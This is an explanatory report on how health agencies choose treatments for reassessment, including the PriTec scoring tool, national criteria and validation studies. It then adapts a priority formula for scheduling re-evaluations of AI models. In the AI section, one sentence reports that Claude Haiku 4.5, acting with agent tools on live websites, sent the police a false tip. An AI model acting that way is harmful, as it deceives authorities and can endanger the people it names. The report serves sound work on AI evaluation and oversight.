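Agencies in different countries look for much the same signs, according to Seo, Park and Lee (2016), in *A systematic review on current status of health technology reassessment*, who reviewed 45 studies to help South Korea design its own system:

- New evidence: a trial, audit or patient registry suggests that a treatment is less safe or less effective than people thought.
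- Time: a set period, such as five years, has passed since the treatment was introduced.
- Variation in use: some regions or doctors use the treatment far more than others, or its use changes sharply over a few years.
- Conflict with guidelines: doctors keep using a treatment that current guidelines advise against.
- Nominations: doctors, patients or officials ask for a review.

Nominations take the least effort to collect, but they leave gaps. *Health technology reassessment in the Brazilian public health system* reports that most requests came from the health ministry and related bodies, and that the reviews clustered around a few diseases, such as rheumatoid arthritis and HIV. Brazil's agency assessed 18 cancer technologies during the study period and reviewed none of them again.

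Agencies can find candidates for reassessment more systematically by searching payment records. In *Moving low value care lists into action* (Soril, Seixas and colleagues, 2018), researchers in British Columbia started with 1,350 published recommendations against particular treatments and tests. They could look up only 74 of them in the province's records. Of the rest, 474 concerned drugs, which were outside the local committee's remit, and 552 depended on details that billing codes don't capture, such as whether a patient was "low-risk". Doctors were still using 47 of the 74, and nine of these had cost more than a million Canadian dollars in at least one year. Those nine became the candidates because they were the most expensive practices that could be found in the records, though they may not be the most harmful.

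An agency may compile a good list of candidates for reassessment and then not use it. Monash Health, a Melbourne hospital network whose disinvestment programme had little success, compiled a catalogue of 184 evidence-based opportunities for disinvestment. *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 6* (Harris, Allen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the programme then considered 19 proposals, none of them from the catalogue, chose four as pilots and put one into practice. *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 11* (Harris, Allen and colleagues, 2018) reports that members of the steering committee suggested most of the proposals at meetings, and that the committee favoured likely "quick wins". The team had also prepared a ranking tool, but never tested it because the hospital ran out of money for the equipment purchases it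 was meant to rank.

### How PriTec scores a treatment

PriTec is a free web tool that ranks possibly obsolete treatments for review. A health technology agency in Galicia, Spain, developed it with colleagues from other regions. The user scores each treatment from 1 to 9 on each of ten criteria, and a higher score makes the review more urgent. According to *Prioritisation of Techonologies*, published by the Galician health service (Sergas), 29 managers, clinicians and members of the public chose the criteria and their weights.

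| Domain | Weight | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Population and users | 36.66% | The disease is common; it does serious harm; many patients receive the treatment; patients prefer the alternatives |
| Risk and benefit | 36.66% | The treatment works less well than the alternatives; it has worse side effects; it poses more risk to staff or the environment |
| Costs, organisation and other | 26.67% | The alternatives are better value; the treatment takes more resources to run; withdrawing it would have ethical, cultural or legal benefits |

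The panel originally gave 20% of the weight to a fourth domain, on the technology itself. The designers dropped it because two of its criteria received doubtful scores and the third overlapped with the definition of an obsolete treatment. They divided its 20% equally among the other three domains.

A common treatment that is slightly worse than its alternatives might average 8 for population, 4 for risk and benefit, and 5 for costs, giving it a weighted score of about 5.7 (0.3666 × 8 + 0.3666 × 4 + 0.2667 × 5). A rarely used but dangerous treatment that averages 3, 9 and 5 would get the same score. The tool ranks the two equally because adding the scores lets frequent use make up for mild harm, but many doctors would want to review the dangerous treatment first.

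PriTec is meant to reflect how much difference stopping funding for a treatment would make. It doesn't estimate how likely a review is to settle whether funding should stop, or how long the review would take. Sergas also concedes that ten criteria may be too many for a long list. Fifty treatments would need 500 scores, some of them requiring a literature search.

Sergas' *Prioritisation of New Health Technologies for Post-Introduction Observation* is a sister version for treatments that have recently come into use. It lists 14 criteria, several of which would suit AI models better than the original ten. These include whether people may use the product for unapproved purposes, whether the early studies were too small or short to reveal rare harms, and whether the product is mainly for vulnerable people.

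### What other countries count

The table shows the criteria that Seo and colleagues found in Britain, Canada and Australia, and those chosen for South Korea.

| Country | Main ways to find candidates | Criteria for ranking them |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Benefit to patients and the health system; disease impact; cost; evidence reviews and guidelines | Budget impact; existing alternatives; patient safety; small benefit; close balance of risk and benefit; no effect on vulnerable groups |
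| Canada and Australia | New evidence; variation in use; controversy; nominations; conflict with guidelines | Cost; potential impact; cost-effective alternative; disease burden; enough evidence; scope for temporary funding while evidence is collected; futility |
| South Korea | Safety; disputed or new evidence; changes and variation in use; proposals from officials, doctors and patients | Safety; efficacy; amount of evidence; disease burden; potential impact of the review; use; cost-effectiveness |

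When choosing what to reassess, Canada, Australia and South Korea all consider how much evidence exists, which roughly indicates whether a review can reach a conclusion. None of the lists of criteria includes how long a review would take.

*Deliberative process of health technology reassessment by health technology assessment agency* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a South Korean system in which anyone can propose a topic by email, and the agency also looks for candidates itself. Experts discard unsuitable topics. A committee then scores the rest on safety, effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, social impact and the feasibility of a review, and the agency reviews those that score at least 70 out of 100. A fixed pass mark is simple, but in a busy year more topics could pass than the agency has staff to review.

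People disagree about which criteria matter most. Kamaruzaman, Grieve and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholders’ perspectives on disinvestment of low-value healthcare interventions and practices in Malaysia*, asked 153 people in the Malaysian health system to rank six criteria. Clinical effectiveness came first, cost and cost-effectiveness second, and equity last, though the researchers among the respondents put cost above effectiveness. The ranking shows only relative importance, and everyone interviewed afterward supported including equity. Some feared that cuts would hurt patients with rare diseases.

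### Whether the rankings pick the right candidates

Nobody seems to have tested whether PriTec or any of the national lists picks the treatments that most need a review. The developers of a later version, with 15 criteria, tested its reliability on the yearly work plan of Spain's health technology agencies. *OP71 PriTec Tool 2* (2022) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This suggests that users score treatments fairly consistently, but they could still agree on treatments that don't most need a review.

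The closest thing to a real test comes from reviews of medical evidence, which also go out of date. In 2009, researchers rated how urgently 11 such reviews needed updating. They searched a small set of leading journals for new studies and asked experts whether each conclusion still held. The US agency that had paid for the reviews then commissioned full updates of nine of them, including two rated low priority, which made it possible to check the ratings for misses as well as false alarms.

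In *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings with the updates. Neither low-priority review had changed in substance, and the original rating matched the later one for seven of the nine reviews. Agreement beyond chance was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of 85 conclusions that the quick check had marked as still valid, only one was clearly wrong.

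The result is encouraging because the quick check took far less work than a full update. But nine reviews is a small sample, and the team that made the predictions also judged their accuracy. The test also measured whether the evidence had changed, and a health system may keep funding a treatment even after the evidence on it changes.

Other figures give a rough idea of how often a new review changes an earlier conclusion or decision. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found that the conclusion changed in eight of 52 updated reviews, or 15%. South Korea's agency reassessed 262 cases between 2018 and 2023. Shin and colleagues report 17 changes to insurance coverage and five removals from the list of uncovered treatments, about 8% in total. Some decisions may still have been pending, and many of the reassessments were about whether to extend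 coverage, so the 8% isn't a rate of disinvestment.

### A ranking rule for AI models

Evaluators of AI models are also short of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, with a fraction of the developer's staff and computing budget. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), assessors given three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't build special test software or repeat failed tests.

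The signs that health agencies look for have close counterparts in AI. A better elicitation method is new evidence, and a rise in emotional conversations is a change in use. The EU's expert panel can nominate a model by sending an alert. The behavioural triggers proposed by Abraham and Bucknall would add models whose answers have shifted. Together these signs could easily produce more candidates than evaluators can test, so the candidates need ranking. A simple way is to estimate how much good each day of evaluation would do:

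priority = (chance that the review changes the decision × harm avoided if it does) ÷ evaluation days

The first term is the chance that a review will change the decision. For that to happen, the model must have a serious fault, the tests must find it, and somebody must act on the result. If the chances of these are 20%, 70% and 70%, the combined chance is about 10%. If the company would ignore the result, the review has a priority of zero, however dangerous the model is.

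Suppose a developer has 80 evaluation days and three candidates. All the numbers are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Model | Chance of changing the decision | Harm avoided | Days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.02 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Older model newly given agent tools | 0.10 | 300 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Little-used model | 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 0.2 |

The older model comes first, even though the flagship has more users. The developer recently tested the flagship with its current tools, so another review is unlikely to change much. The developer tested the older model as a chatbot, and those tests are weak evidence of what the model will do when it can fill in forms on live websites, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent the police a false tip.

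With 80 days, the evaluators can finish both reviews, but the order still matters because people keep using the models in the meantime. Reviewing the older model has an expected benefit of 30 units (0.10 × 300), and reviewing the flagship has an expected benefit of 20. If those benefits build up evenly over a year, the developer loses about 6 units to waiting if it reviews the older model first, and nearly 10 if it reviews the flagship first.

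The order matters more if an emergency takes up 20 of the 80 days. A developer that ranked models by number of users would spend the remaining 60 days on the flagship, for an expected benefit of 20 units. If it followed the rule instead, it would review the other two models in 25 days, for 31 units, and have 35 days left to start on the flagship.

The rule can go wrong when reviews are long and a partial review is worthless. If the older model's chance were only 5%, it would still rank first, with a priority of 0.75. But with 60 days available, the flagship review would be worth 20 units, more than the 16 units from the two smaller reviews together. When there are only a few candidates, the developer should compare combinations of reviews as well as individual priorities.

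### If the guesses are wrong

The next table shows how the priorities change with different guesses.

| Change to the example | Flagship | Older model | Little-used model | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship's chance doubles to 4%, older model's halves to 5% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Unchanged |
| Flagship's chance is 10% | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Flagship first |
| Harm avoided for the older model is 50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Flagship first |
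| Little-used model's chance is 10% | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.4 | Little-used model second |
| Every model's chance is 10% | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.4 | Flagship first |

The older model's first place is fairly secure, because the flagship would rank above it only if the flagship's chance were above 9%, four and a half times the original guess of 2%. The flagship's second place is much less certain, because the little-used model would rank above it if its own chance were about 8% rather than the original 5%.

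The last row is the most informative. If a developer applied the same rate to all three models, such as one based on the health figures, the flagship would narrowly come first. The older model leads only because its tools changed after its last tests, which is a specific reason to expect its review to matter more. Without such a reason, it would make more sense to rank the models by likely harm per day of work.

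### Objections to the rule

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. No AI developer has published a record of how often its re-evaluations changed a decision, and the health figures of 8% and 15% come from very different kinds of review. Numerical scores can also seem more precise than they are, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. A developer should therefore use ranges and treat models with similar priorities as tied. It could also record its guesses before each review and compare them with the results. If it gave each of 30 reviews a 10% chance of changing a decision, about three should have done so. It should also occasionally review a randomly chosen low-ranked model to look for dangers its ranking missed.

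Simple tests can improve the guesses before anyone commits to a long review. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, recommend starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. One example is HonestCyberEval, a hacking test that shows the model which piece of code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success is only a weak sign of danger, but it justifies a more realistic test.

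Suppose a two-day screening test would flag the flagship in 90% of the cases where a full review would change the decision, and in 30% of the others. It would flag the model about 31% of the time. If the evaluators do the full review only after a flag, they spend about 21 days on average instead of 60 and keep 90% of the expected benefit. The flagship's priority rises from 0.33 to about 0.87. This works only if the screening test draws out the model's abilities properly.

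A second objection is that rare catastrophes dominate the sum. Suppose reviewing the flagship also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster of 10 million units. This adds 1,000 units to the expected benefit and raises the flagship's priority to 17, far above everything else. If the chance is one in a million, the priority is only 0.5 and the older model stays first. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. Ziosi and colleagues point out that historical data on severe, unlikely AI harms are sparse or absent, and that researchers have not worked out how far expert judgment can fill the gap.

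Leaving catastrophes out would be wrong, since preventing them may be the best reason to re-evaluate a model. A developer could instead reserve part of its evaluation time for models close to a capability threshold, and use the rule to rank those models separately from the rest. The developer would still have to judge how much time to reserve, but people could see and dispute that choice more easily than a tiny probability hidden in a formula.

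The sum can also hide serious harm to a small group. A model that badly affects a few thousand isolated users might rank below one that mildly inconveniences millions. Britain and the sister version of PriTec both consider vulnerable groups, and an AI developer could do the same by weighting harm to them more heavily.

The third objection is the hardest to answer. Estimating harm requires knowing who uses a model and for what, and developers hold most of that information. Researchers in British Columbia could search the province's payment records, and South Korea's agency works mainly from insurance claims that cover nearly the whole population. Ziosi and colleagues describe AI usage data as limited and mostly voluntary, and say that outsiders often rely on surveys and companies' own summaries.

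Outsiders can estimate parts of the formula. They can often see when a company has given an old model new tools, and they know roughly how long their own tests take. They mostly lack the information to estimate the harm term. Developers could help a great deal by publishing a few figures for each model, such as how many people use it and how much of that use involves agent tools. The EU's AI Office can also demand this information.

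In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That could give evaluators the usage data they need, but companies still control the terms of most outside evaluations, according to the same paper. A developer that chooses which models its evaluators examine could steer them away from a profitable one. It should therefore publish its ranking of models and the estimates behind it, and let evaluators spend some of their time on models they choose themselves.
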